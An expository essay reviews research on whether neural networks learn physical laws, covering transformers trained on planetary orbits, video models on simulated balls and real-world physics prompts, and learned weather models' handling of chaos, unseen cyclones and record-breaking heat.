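The orbit of a planet around a single star is far easier to predict than Rule 110. Each step of a simulation takes little arithmetic and, as with Rule 90, an exact shortcut gives the state at any later time without computing the steps in between. A network trained on orbits might learn the steps or the shortcut, or it might learn rules that fit the training orbits and little else. Researchers have trained transformers on simulated planets to see which they learn, and others have run similar tests on video models using colliding balls.

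### One step under Newton's law

Put the star at the origin and give the planet a position (x, y) and a velocity (vx, vy). The star pulls the planet towards itself. For each unit of the planet's mass the force is GM/r², where r is the distance between them, M is the star's mass and G is the gravitational constant. A simulation moves the planet forward by a short time dt like this:

r = √(x² + y²)

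k = GM/r³

vx becomes vx − k·x·dt, and vy becomes vy − k·y·dt

x becomes x + vx·dt, and y becomes y + vy·dt

The formula for k contains r³ rather than r² because multiplying by x and y to give the force its direction adds a factor of r. If each multiplication, addition, division or square root counts as one operation, the step takes 16. More accurate methods calculate the force several times per step and take a few dozen operations.

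A transformer does about two operations per parameter for every token, one multiplication and one addition. For a network of 109 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, this is roughly 2 × 10^8 operations per token, more than ten million times the 16 that Newton's step takes. So if such a network fails to learn the step, it can't be for lack of computation. Too few layers is also an unlikely reason, since the longest chain of operations that must be done in order is ten, and one layer can approximate several of them at once. But training doesn't favour methods that need less computation either, because the network does the same amount of arithmetic whatever it computes, and the loss measures only the accuracy of the result.

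The exact shortcut comes from Johannes Kepler, who found in the 17th century that planets move on ellipses with the sun at one focus. Let a and b be half the ellipse's length and half its width, and e its eccentricity, which measures how far it departs from a circle. Then, with coordinates along the ellipse's own axes,

T = E − e·sin E

x = a(cos E − e), y = b·sin E

T is an angle that grows at a constant rate, by 2π each orbit. Software solves the first equation for E and puts the result into the other two. Predicting the planet's position a thousand years ahead takes no more computation than predicting it for next week.

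### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They generated ten million sequences, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence listed the positions of up to ten planets in an imaginary solar system, at intervals of a week or six months. They left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse. Their software computed the positions from Kepler's equation, so the data itself came from a shortcut rather than a step-by-step simulation of gravity.

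To turn positions into tokens, the researchers divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. They then trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for, and a perfect score is 1. Based on their figures, repeating a planet's last position would already score about 0.998, so comparing errors shows the network's advantage more clearly. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position at one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at a hundred steps ahead.

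Kepler also predicted the motion of planets well without knowing about forces. To find out whether the network had learned about forces, Vafa and colleagues tested how it adapted to new tasks. This method is called an inductive bias probe, though unlike an ordinary probe, it does not involve examining the network's internals. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in one particular way when the data allow several. For example, someone who thinks about orbits in terms of masses, positions and velocities will fill gaps with rules about those quantities.

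The researchers invented a quantity, a randomly weighted sum of the numbers in the Newtonian state. They computed it at one point in each of 100 sequences and fine-tuned a copy of the network, meaning they trained it further, on these 100 examples. They did this for 100 such quantities, using a separate copy for each, and ran every copy on the same unseen sequences. If the original network worked from the state, each copy should give similar outputs for two sequences in nearly the same state, whichever quantity it had learned, and should usually give different outputs for sequences in different states. The researchers measured how close the outputs were for many pairs of sequences and compared this with the result for an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state as its input.

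The network often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones. Networks trained on the board game Othello also did poorly on this probe. However, a network could represent the state and still fail the probe, if it does so in a form that 100 examples aren't enough to bring out.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the remaining points were poor. Next, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a much larger set of systems and applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The correct formula was F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the search returned a different formula for each of five samples of systems, which they called galaxies. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which leaves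 out distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search applied to the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

The researchers concluded that the network behaves as if it had a separate law for each sample, and they described what it had learned as piecemeal heuristics. Their evidence doesn't fully support this. The five galaxies were drawn at random from one test set, and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, with no obvious way to tell the galaxies apart. More probably, its predictions follow no short formula, and the search fitted their errors differently each time. In either case, the network wasn't using Newton's law.

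The comparison may also be unfair to the network, because the oracle received the masses and the network didn't. The force on a planet depends on its mass. Its orbit doesn't reveal that mass, because heavy and light planets follow practically the same path. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and their motion reveals the masses. This network did no better on the probe, and the search found that its force was proportional to m₁/exp(r).

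Three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were tested on a smaller version of the force task. The prompt listed a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of those times, but didn't label the ten numbers as forces. Most of the force predictions for the other times were poor, although any of these models could have written out Newton's law on request. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have since replaced all three.

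### How many past positions the network sees

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigate why the transformer failed and point to three choices in its design.

The first was the bins. Training starts by giving each of the 7,000 bins a random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn which are close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues examined the lists in Vafa's trained network and found that a linear probe could recover the coordinates only with an R² of 0.86. In the recovered map, a circle of positions appeared as four fuzzy clouds. In small experiments on simple waves, the map improved with more training data and got worse with more bins. According to the formula they fitted, doubling the number of bins multiplies the map's error, 1 − R², by about 2.5, and offsetting that takes about 2.2 times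 as much data.

The bins also hide the effect of gravity. Each was 0.014 astronomical units wide (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun). Over a week, the sun's pull bends the Earth's path by about one bin's width. For a planet as far out as Neptune, the bend is about a thousandth of a bin, so a few weekly positions don't show it. Still, a poor map can't be the whole explanation. A network that predicts positions as well as Vafa's did must have learned, in some form, which bins are neighbours, and Liu, Sanborn and colleagues accept that it could store the map in a way that a linear probe would miss.

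The obvious alternative is to use raw coordinates instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues saw the same problem when they gave a network 50 points of an orbit and let it generate the next 50. Small errors quickly grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The network had trained only on correct past positions, so it had not learned to recover from its own mistakes. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this. With a moderate amount of noise, the networks that used raw coordinates did better than those that used bins at every size of training set.

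Even these networks didn't represent force accurately, and the third choice explains why. In the simulation step above, the velocity is just the planet's last displacement divided by dt. Substituting this removes the velocity from the update:

next position = 2 × current position − previous position − (GM·dt²/r³) × current position

Suppose the Earth moves on a perfect circle and each step lasts a week. This formula predicts next week's position from the current position and last week's to within about 2,600 kilometres, a fifth of the Earth's diameter. If those positions are exact and GM is known, the formula needs no earlier ones. But transformers normally take a long history as input, so Liu, Sanborn and colleagues varied how many past positions the network could use.

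Linear probes recovered the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999 when the network was given two past positions, and about 0.9 when it was given 100. They recovered the ellipse's length and width, and a vector that points to the planet's closest approach to the sun, with an R² of about 0.998 for 100 positions but only about 0.9 for two. As the history grew from two positions to 100, the probes recovered the force steadily less well and the ellipse steadily better.

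Longer histories also gave more accurate predictions, because they average out noise. Here, a planet on a typical orbit moves about 0.2 units between observations. If each coordinate has noise of 0.1, the difference between two positions has an error of about 0.14, so it gives only a very rough estimate of the velocity. An ellipse fitted to 100 noisy points is far more certain. Training for accuracy therefore favors the ellipse, and the researchers obtained the force from the network only by withholding information that would have improved its predictions.

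The method Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used wouldn't transfer directly to Vafa's data. They gave every star the same mass, whereas Vafa's stars ranged from half the sun's mass to five times it, and the strength of a star's pull can't be determined from two positions. They also relied on linear probes and didn't test whether the network uses the force to find the next position. There is some reason to doubt that it does. The most elongated orbits in their data pass within 0.1 units of the sun, where applying the two-position formula once would put the planet about four units off course. A network that predicts those passages well must use a more elaborate calculation than one Newtonian step.

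### An ellipse and a passing star

An ellipse fitted to a planet's orbit describes the entire path with a few numbers. The formula is exact for any planet bound to a single star, whatever the size or shape of its orbit, so it is more than a loose set of rules. It also differs from step-by-step simulation, because it predicts a later position without working out the ones in between. Given the star's mass, the ellipse and the planet's place on it carry the same information as the planet's position and velocity, so a network that uses them has a world model, but in different variables from Newton's.

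The two methods give different predictions when something changes the ellipse. Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, and a second star, as heavy as the sun, passes at a distance of 3 on the planet's side. If the sun's pull on the planet is 1, the star, which is 2 away from the planet, pulls it with a strength of 1/4 and pulls the sun in the same direction with a strength of 1/9. Relative to the sun, the star therefore pulls the planet outward with a strength of 5/36, about 14% of the sun's pull.

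A programmer can account for a passing star by adding its pull to the simulation, which otherwise runs as before. The formula for an ellipse has no term for that pull. At first, all 100 past positions lie on the old ellipse, so the predictor keeps predicting positions on it while the planet drifts away. Once the star has gone, the planet settles into a new ellipse, if it hasn't escaped. But for a long time the 100 positions include some from the old orbit and some from the encounter, and no single ellipse fits them all.

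The trained two-position network would also make errors during the encounter. It has no input for the star's position, and its training data included no second star, so it would leave out the extra 14%. But it would start each prediction from the planet's actual last two positions, and soon after the star had left, those would again be enough for an accurate prediction.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues go further and speculate, without reporting a test, that a network that has found the force law could predict motions far outside its training data as reliably as familiar ones. This is true of Newton's law itself, but a network may have learned the force only over the distances in its training data. Limiting it to two past positions doesn't ensure that it has learned the right force at ten times those distances.

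### Simulated balls inside and outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) ran a direct test of this kind with even simpler physics in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They used a simulator to make videos of a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling in an arc. They trained diffusion models to continue each video from its first three frames, which are enough to show how fast the balls are moving. Simulating a ball at constant speed takes one addition per coordinate per frame.

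Inside the training range, the models were nearly perfect. A large model trained on three million videos of a ball moving at constant speed had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error from measuring speed in the simulator's own videos. When the ball's size or speed lay outside the training range, the same model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and three million videos. An even larger model did no better outside the range.

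In one further test of what the models had learned, the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls. Given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled one of the two groups. In another test, a model trained on fast balls moving in both directions sometimes made a slow ball moving right reverse direction. A ball moving right is closer in velocity to the fast balls moving left when it is slow than when it is fast, which may be why the model drew on the wrong examples. Shape had especially little influence on the predictions. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a blue square, and in all 1,400 tests of color against shape, the model kept the color and changed the shape.

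Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", meaning that the models imitate the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. This describes those failures well but is too simple to account for the successes. When the gap between slow and fast balls was narrower, the models usually filled it correctly. They also predicted collisions at pairs of speeds missing from the training data, provided the data surrounded those pairs on all sides. A smooth curve fitted to the examples would similarly be accurate between them and unreliable beyond them.

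The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. In these tests, several objects fell and collided. Each scene used four of eight object types, which gave 70 possible combinations, and the researchers kept ten for testing. After the largest model was trained on six combinations, human judges found 67% of its test videos physically abnormal. Training on thirty combinations reduced this to 18%, and training on sixty reduced it to 10%. A smaller model trained on all sixty reached 24%, so model size also helped. The researchers credit the variety of combinations, but they made 100,000 videos for each one, so the amount of data also rose tenfold.

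### Chains of collisions

Some simulations take little compute but can't fit in one forward pass. In *The Seriality Gap in Video Diffusion Models*, Diaz Chao, Preechakul and colleagues (2026) trained video models on balls that bounce around a square box without friction. With one ball, an exact shortcut gives its position without working out each bounce. Suppose the box is 10 units wide and a ball 3 units from the left wall moves right at 4 units per second. If the right wall weren't there, the ball would be 27 units from the left wall after six seconds. The motion repeats every 20 units, the distance across the box and back, so the ball is 7 units from the left wall. With five balls, each collision changes which collisions come next, and nobody knows a general shortcut.

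The standard type of video model refines all the frames of a clip together. In clips of five balls, its errors rose as the clips grew longer and included more collisions. With one ball the errors stayed level, so length alone didn't cause the rise. Small mistakes building up over a long clip don't fully explain the errors either, because the researchers measured them over only five frames at a time. They took the balls' positions and speeds from a generated frame, ran the true simulator for five frames, and compared the result with the model's frames. Failures included balls passing through each other, splitting in two and swapping colours.

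The model used far more computation than the simulator. The simulator's computation grows linearly with the number of frames, while part of the model's grows quadratically. Going beyond about 50 rounds of noise removal brought no consistent gain, which fits the theorem on diffusion models by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues. Adding layers helped more than making each layer wider. Generating the video in order, with each short block of frames starting from the blocks before it, helped most. Errors then barely changed as the clips grew longer.

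A model can fail to learn a simulation that takes little compute for at least two reasons. The five-ball models had too few sequential steps. The orbit networks had enough to compute a Newtonian step, but other ways of predicting the next position worked as well or better. Generating frames in order solves only the shortage of steps, and Diaz Chao and colleagues warn that in natural video, a model with enough steps may still use its capacity to make the result look right.

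### Video models in 2026

The experiments with balls used small models trained on a single kind of scene. Commercial and open video generators are trained on vast amounts of real footage, and their developers often describe them as world simulators. Several groups tested this claim in 2026 by measuring the motion in generated videos.

In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave ten video generators a starting image and a prompt that specified gravity, friction and speed. They tracked the objects in each video, then reran a simulation of the same scene with different values until its motion matched the video's. The model most accurate on gravity had a typical error of 73.5%, compared with 3.6% when the researchers applied the same method to correct videos. When the prompt specified the Moon's gravity, 1.62 metres per second squared, this model made an object fall as if gravity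 were 11.8, stronger than on Earth. Across the ten models, the gravity in the video had almost no relation to the gravity in the prompt.

Kang's account would suggest that a model given an unusual value falls back on the nearest value in its training data. Another guess is that it always falls back on one default, such as the Earth's gravity. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *PhysWeep*, tested both ideas on three open models and found that neither fitted. In two of the models, the strength of gravity depended mainly on the seed, the number that determines the random noise from which generation starts, almost regardless of the strength requested. Each video looked consistent, so a viewer who judged only whether the motion seemed natural would miss the failure. The models were fairly old, though, and the test scenes were plain drawings unlike most of their training footage.

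The generators may still have learned some physics despite these failures. A model might predict motion well from visual input but fail to connect a number in the prompt with that motion. Tests that require only physically consistent results avoid this problem, and models score better on them, though still far from perfectly. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured simple relationships, such as whether two pendulums of equal length swing in time, and the best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100 over 40 tasks. In an example from *Principia* (2026), Google's Veo 3.1 correctly showed a solid cylinder rolling down a slope faster than a hollow one, but in a collision test it showed the blocks travelling equal distances when the distances should have differed. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) reports that Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2 did much better than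 two open models but scored lower on physics than on showing the right objects.

Training on suitable examples can improve a model's response to prompts. Li, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one open model on simulated videos that covered many values of gravity, friction and speed, and added a component that feeds the numbers in the prompt to the model more directly. On four types of interaction left out of training, the error in speed fell from 93% to 13–16%, and the error in gravity from 140% to 40–69%. But those four types used familiar objects and the same ranges of values as the training videos. The test therefore covered new combinations, where Kang's models had also improved with more varied data. It did not cover values beyond the training range, where Kang's models had failed.

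## Weather forecasts from physics equations and from learned models

For more than half a century, forecasters have computed the weather step by step from the equations for moving air, because no formula gives next week's weather directly, as an ellipse gives a planet's position next year. Since 2022 they have also had learned models, trained on records of past weather. Meteorologists can compare simulation with learned prediction unusually thoroughly, because both kinds of model forecast the same atmosphere and can be checked against new observations every day.

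### Short steps and long jumps

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the wind, temperature, humidity and pressure in each one. The equations give each value's rate of change, based on the current values in the cell and its neighbours. For example, if a wind of 10 metres per second blows into a cell from a neighbour that is 9 kilometres away and two degrees warmer, the cell warms by about 0.13 degrees a minute. The program multiplies all such rates by a short time step, updates every cell and repeats the process. The steps have to be short because applying this rate for a whole hour would warm the cell by eight degrees, making it far hotter than the neighbour that was heating it.

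The usual benchmark is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) describes the HRES cells as about 9 kilometres wide, in 137 layers. That makes more than 800 million cells in total.

Many thunderstorms are smaller than a grid cell, so the equations can't represent them directly. Numerical models therefore simulate the large movements of air and use heuristic formulas, called parameterisations, to estimate the combined effect of smaller processes from the average conditions in each cell.

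A learned model predicts the weather with a neural network instead of equations for air. Most learned models are trained on ERA5, a record of past global weather that ECMWF made by combining observations with runs of an older numerical model with cells about 31 kilometres wide. The training data usually start in 1979. The network takes the state of the whole atmosphere at one time as input and is trained to output its state 6, 12 or 24 hours later. GraphCast, for example, uses 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe and predicts their values six hours later in one forward pass. A ten-day forecast takes 40 passes, with the output of each pass fed back in as input. Pangu-Weather, developed by Huawei, has a network that predicts 24 hours ahead, so it needs only ten passes.

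Numerical and learned weather models both produce rollouts, but a numerical model computes how the air moves, cools and forms cloud at many moments between noon and six o'clock. The learned model goes straight from the noon map to the six o'clock map, and its training doesn't require its layers to represent the hours in between. These six-hour steps also omit information that some users need. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of learned models during the South Asian monsoon, found that six-hourly forecasts miss much of the rapid variation in rainfall and so represent extreme rain poorly.

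Learned models still depend on numerical ones. Numerical systems supply the training data, and they usually also estimate the state of the atmosphere from the latest observations. The learned model starts its forecast from that estimate.

### What a ten-day forecast takes

Numerical forecasting requires supercomputers that can solve millions of equations several times a day, according to the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*. A learned model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 took about one minute to produce a 15-day forecast on an H200 processor, while Google DeepMind's GenCast took about 30 minutes on an H100 or H200.

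GenCast takes longer because it is a diffusion model. Each 12-hour step needs 39 passes through its network, or 780 passes for a ten-day forecast. FourCastNet 3 needs only one pass for each six hours, or 40 for ten days. These times are for a single forecast. Forecasting centres usually run an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that differ slightly, to estimate how likely each outcome is. This multiplies the computation by the number of forecasts in the ensemble.

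In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) say that learned models are 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than numerical models. This ratio makes more sense as a comparison of total computing than of waiting time, since a numerical model spreads its work over many processors. If a learned model takes 40 seconds to produce a forecast, a numerical model 10,000 times slower would take more than four days, but ECMWF starts a new HRES forecast every 12 hours.

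These savings didn't reduce average accuracy. In their review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report that GraphCast beat HRES on 90% of 1,380 measures, which covered different variables, heights and lead times. GenCast beat ECMWF's physics ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

### Forecasts without butterflies

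People often use "butterfly effect" for any system in which small errors grow, but meteorologists also use it for a fixed limit on how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however small the initial error. The limit arises because small errors in the atmosphere grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes a day to double from one unit to two, half a day to double from half a unit to one, a quarter of a day for the doubling before that, and so on. It will then reach two units within two days no matter how small it was at the start, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... never exceeds 2. Better observations therefore extend the forecast by less and less. If errors instead doubled every day whatever their size, each halving of the initial error would add a full day of useful forecast, with no limit in principle.

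Earlier work by Tobias Selz and George Craig had found this effect missing from learned models. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. They started groups of 16 forecasts from slightly different states and measured how quickly the winds in each group diverged. In two numerical models, the smallest differences grew faster than larger ones, increasing by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the learned models, differences grew at the same steady rate whatever their size. The learned models were still chaotic, and with larger initial differences they behaved much like the numerical ones.

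The researchers then trained networks to predict the state of the atmosphere 24 hours earlier, using the same design and the same 40 years of ERA5 data as for forecasting, but with input and output swapped. To measure skill, they took the predicted and actual patterns of high and low pressure about five kilometres up, subtracted the normal pattern for the date from each, and correlated the results. By convention, a forecast is useful while this correlation stays above 0.6. The forecasting network was useful up to 9.1 days ahead, and the "backcasting" network up to 6.5 days back.

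A numerical model can't recover past weather by running its equations backwards, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the atmosphere and the reversed equations magnify them. For example, when heat spreads along a rod, a ripple of temperature shrinks in proportion to e^(−κk²t), where k is 2π divided by the ripple's wavelength, κ measures how quickly heat spreads through the rod, and t is time. In reverse, the ripple grows in proportion to e^(κk²t). Even if a computer stores numbers to 16 decimal places, its rounding error in that ripple becomes as large as an ordinary signal once κk²t reaches about 37. Ripples half as wide reach that point in a quarter of the time, so the finest ones overwhelm the calculation almost at once.

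The backcasting network avoids this by estimating which of the states that really occur was most likely to come a day before the present one, rather than running anything in reverse. For example, a storm over Ireland today was probably over the Atlantic yesterday. Such a guess is consistent with the laws of thermodynamics. The past was still harder to predict than the future, and forecasts stayed useful for 1.4 times as many days as backcasts. The gap was largest in the tropics, where heating and mixing are strongest and presumably destroy more of the evidence about earlier states.

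Although a film can also run in either direction, Hassanzadeh and colleagues reject the conclusion that learned models treat weather as a mere sequence of pictures. One reason is that other tests have found that the models reproduce some atmospheric dynamics. Sun and colleagues describe one test in which Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam added small local disturbances unlike any pattern in the training data. Learned models still predicted the atmosphere's response.

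### Why leaving out detail helps

To find out why the butterfly effect was missing, Hassanzadeh and colleagues turned to Lorenz 96, a set of equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz devised as a miniature atmosphere. It has eight slow variables arranged in a ring, which represent large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which represent small processes such as clouds. With the settings they used, each slow variable X(i) changes at the rate

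X(i − 1) × [X(i + 1) − X(i − 2)] − X(i) + 20 − S(i)

The product passes disturbances around the ring, −X(i) acts like friction, and the constant 20 supplies energy. S(i) is the sum of the 32 fast variables attached to X(i). The fast variables follow a similar equation but change about ten times as quickly, and the slow variables drive them in turn.

The researchers trained 12 networks of the same design on data from these equations. Half predicted forwards in time and half backwards. Half received all 264 variables and half received only the eight slow ones. Each network's time step was one, five or ten times the numerical solver's, equivalent to about 36 minutes, three hours or six hours of weather.

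The networks with only slow variables and six-hour steps behaved like the learned weather models. They forecast well, could predict the past, and had no butterfly effect. The networks with all the variables and the shortest steps behaved like the equations. Small errors grew very quickly and backward predictions diverged, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times less accurate.

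The growth of very small errors accounts for much of this. Such errors in the slow variables double about every four hours in the true equations, about every three hours in the network with all the data, and about every 30 hours in the network with only slow variables and long steps. Errors in the fast variables grow rapidly and then spread to the slow ones, but a network that never receives the fast variables can't pass on errors in them. Because slow variables with the same values tend to change in similar ways, that network still learns the average effect of the fast ones, which amounts to learning its own parameterisation.

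This is coarse-graining, like grouping the cells of Rule 146 into blocks to get a simpler rule. But here the eight slow variables don't fully determine their own future values, so the learned shortcut can only be approximate.

The difference in accuracy probably has a second cause. All 12 networks were the same size, but those with the full data had to predict 264 variables instead of eight. Even one step ahead, their errors in the slow variables were six or seven times larger than those of the other networks with the same step. A larger network might have narrowed this gap, but it would have been less likely to remove the difference in error growth, because that difference comes from the system the network was imitating.

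Hassanzadeh and colleagues next looked for the same trade-off in Pangu-Weather. Its developers trained four networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours, and normally combine them so that a forecast needs as few steps as possible. The researchers ran each network alone. As the steps got shorter, small errors began to grow faster than large ones, starting at the finest scales and spreading to larger ones, as in a numerical model. The period of useful skill fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the one-hour network.

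Some of that loss may simply come from the one-hour network making 24 passes for each day of forecast instead of one, since each pass adds error. The network also produced more fine detail than ERA5 contains and sometimes became unstable near the poles, so part of its rapid error growth wasn't physical. In Lorenz 96, however, networks with only slow variables had almost the same slow error growth whether they took short or long steps, so extra passes alone don't create a butterfly effect. Nobody has separated the two causes in Pangu-Weather itself.

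These results help explain why learned forecasting works. By a 1994 estimate, forecasters would need about 10^30 years of records to predict the weather by finding a close match in the past, yet learned models are trained on only 40 years. Besides leaving out the fastest-growing errors, a network fits a smooth rule to all of its examples instead of searching for a single match, and it can apply what it learns in one region to another.

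The missing detail is an advantage when forecasting next week's weather, but it may be a problem for networks that imitate the climate over decades, because small processes shape how the climate responds to change. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also ask whether the missing detail contributes to failures on weather more extreme than any in the training data, but their experiments don't test this.

### Storms removed from the training data

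Sun and colleagues tested an earlier version of FourCastNet on unfamiliar weather by removing strong storms from its training data. From the data for 1979 to 2015, they removed every sample in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the samples, including nearly all tropical cyclones of categories 3 to 5. As a control, they removed a quarter of the samples at random but kept the strong storms. They trained five networks on each version of the data, then tested them on 20 cyclones that reached category 5, the strongest category, between 2018 and 2023.

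The networks trained on the full data and on the control data both forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that the pressure would fall to about 988 hPa and then almost level off, barely reaching 980 hPa. The pressure in a category 5 storm falls below 970 hPa. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in their training data, these networks predicted that it would weaken. They did as well as the others on ordinary weather and on the storms' tracks, so a user could not have detected the problem from the rest of their forecasts. The video models that Kang and colleagues trained similarly changed a ball's speed towards speeds in their training data.

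The training data still included many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. These didn't help, probably because they work differently. A tropical cyclone gets its energy from condensing water and has its strongest winds near the centre, while storms at higher latitudes get their energy from the contrast between warm and cold air. Strong cyclones from another tropical ocean did help. Networks trained on strong cyclones from elsewhere but none from the western Pacific predicted that every test storm there would strengthen. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data.

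A later study by Sun's group found the same kind of transfer in rain forecasts. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the region's highest value in the training data. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. Sun's group traced this success to similar events elsewhere in the training data. Hassanzadeh, who worked on both studies, told Smart Cities Dive (2026) that the finding was encouraging and unexpected.

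The cyclone experiment is strong evidence that training data caused the differences between its networks' forecasts, because the networks differed in nothing else. It tested only one older model on one type of event, but Sun and colleagues expect other models that learn in the same way to have the same weakness. The Dubai forecast involved newer models and a real disaster, but it was a single event, and nobody retrained the models without the similar storms. Together, the two cases suggest that learned models can predict weather that is new to a place more easily than weather that appears nowhere in their training data.

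### Records and the conditional mean

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested models on far more events. For each point on land and each month of the year, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, the period most of the learned models were trained on. In 2020, readings broke these records 162,751 times for heat, 32,991 times for cold and 53,345 times for wind. A single heatwave can account for many of these, since it breaks records at neighbouring points and on several days.

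Over all days, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. For record-breaking weather, however, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at almost every lead time (the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it predicts). The learned models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft ceiling near the most extreme values in their training data.

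Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. Developers trained these learned models to minimise average error, usually squared error. Average squared error is lowest when a model predicts the conditional mean, which is the mean of everything that could happen given what is known at the start. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather. If there is a 30% chance of 40 degrees and a 70% chance of 34, the conditional mean is 35.8, a temperature that won't occur, while a physical run might give 40 or 34.

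Suppose that a physical run and the real temperature, both measured in standard deviations from normal, follow bell curves with the same spread and have a correlation of 0.9. The best estimate of the conditional mean is then 0.9 times the run. Over all days, the mean is slightly more accurate, with a typical error of 0.44 compared with 0.45 for the run. On days when the real temperature is 4 standard deviations above normal, the run averages 3.6 with a typical error of 0.59, while the mean averages only 3.24 with a typical error of 0.86. The mean does much worse on these days even though it contains the same information as the run, which can be recovered by dividing the mean by 0.9.

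In this example, the mean also falls short by a further 0.19 for each extra standard deviation of heat, so errors that grow in a straight line aren't enough to show that a model has a ceiling. The slope of the line could distinguish the two, because a hard ceiling at the old record would add a full degree of error for every degree above it, while predicting the mean would add only part of a degree.

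Choosing test days by their outcome causes another problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicted record heat every day would score very well on record days. Zhang and colleagues knew of this and added other tests. In one, they raised or lowered all of a model's forecasts by varying amounts and counted the records it correctly predicted and its false alarms. HRES still performed best.

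Biegert and colleagues instead scored the information in each forecast. They used past pairs of forecasts and outcomes to turn each single forecast into a set of probabilities, assuming only that high values are more likely when the forecast is higher. A model that always predicts 37 degrees before a day of 40 then gets credit for the warning. On this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time. The researchers fitted the probabilities to the same year they tested, so the score measures what a forecaster could get from a model after ideal correction. They also used a much coarser grid than Zhang and colleagues, which may have removed some fine detail from HRES.

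Zhang found that HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times. The conditional mean doesn't easily explain this, because it should matter least when few outcomes are still possible. Biegert's group also gave HRES and three learned models the same starting states and checked them all against the same data. Even when the group scored information alone, HRES was best on records at short lead times, though not consistently at longer ones. Some of these learned models' weakness on records therefore seems to be real.

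### Ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles, which express uncertainty the same way whether a physics model or a learned model produces them. They tested two learned systems from Google, WeatherGen (a version of GenCast) and WeatherNext2, against ECMWF's physics ensemble on forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London was higher than all 50 members of the physics ensemble had forecast even 12 hours ahead, while the learned ensembles gave it a substantial probability.

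An ensemble could catch more records by predicting them too often, so the researchers also used scores that penalise false alarms. At three days ahead, WeatherNext2's error in the predicted probability of a record was 24% lower than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. The physics ensemble was too confident, with records happening about 1.5 times as often as it predicted.

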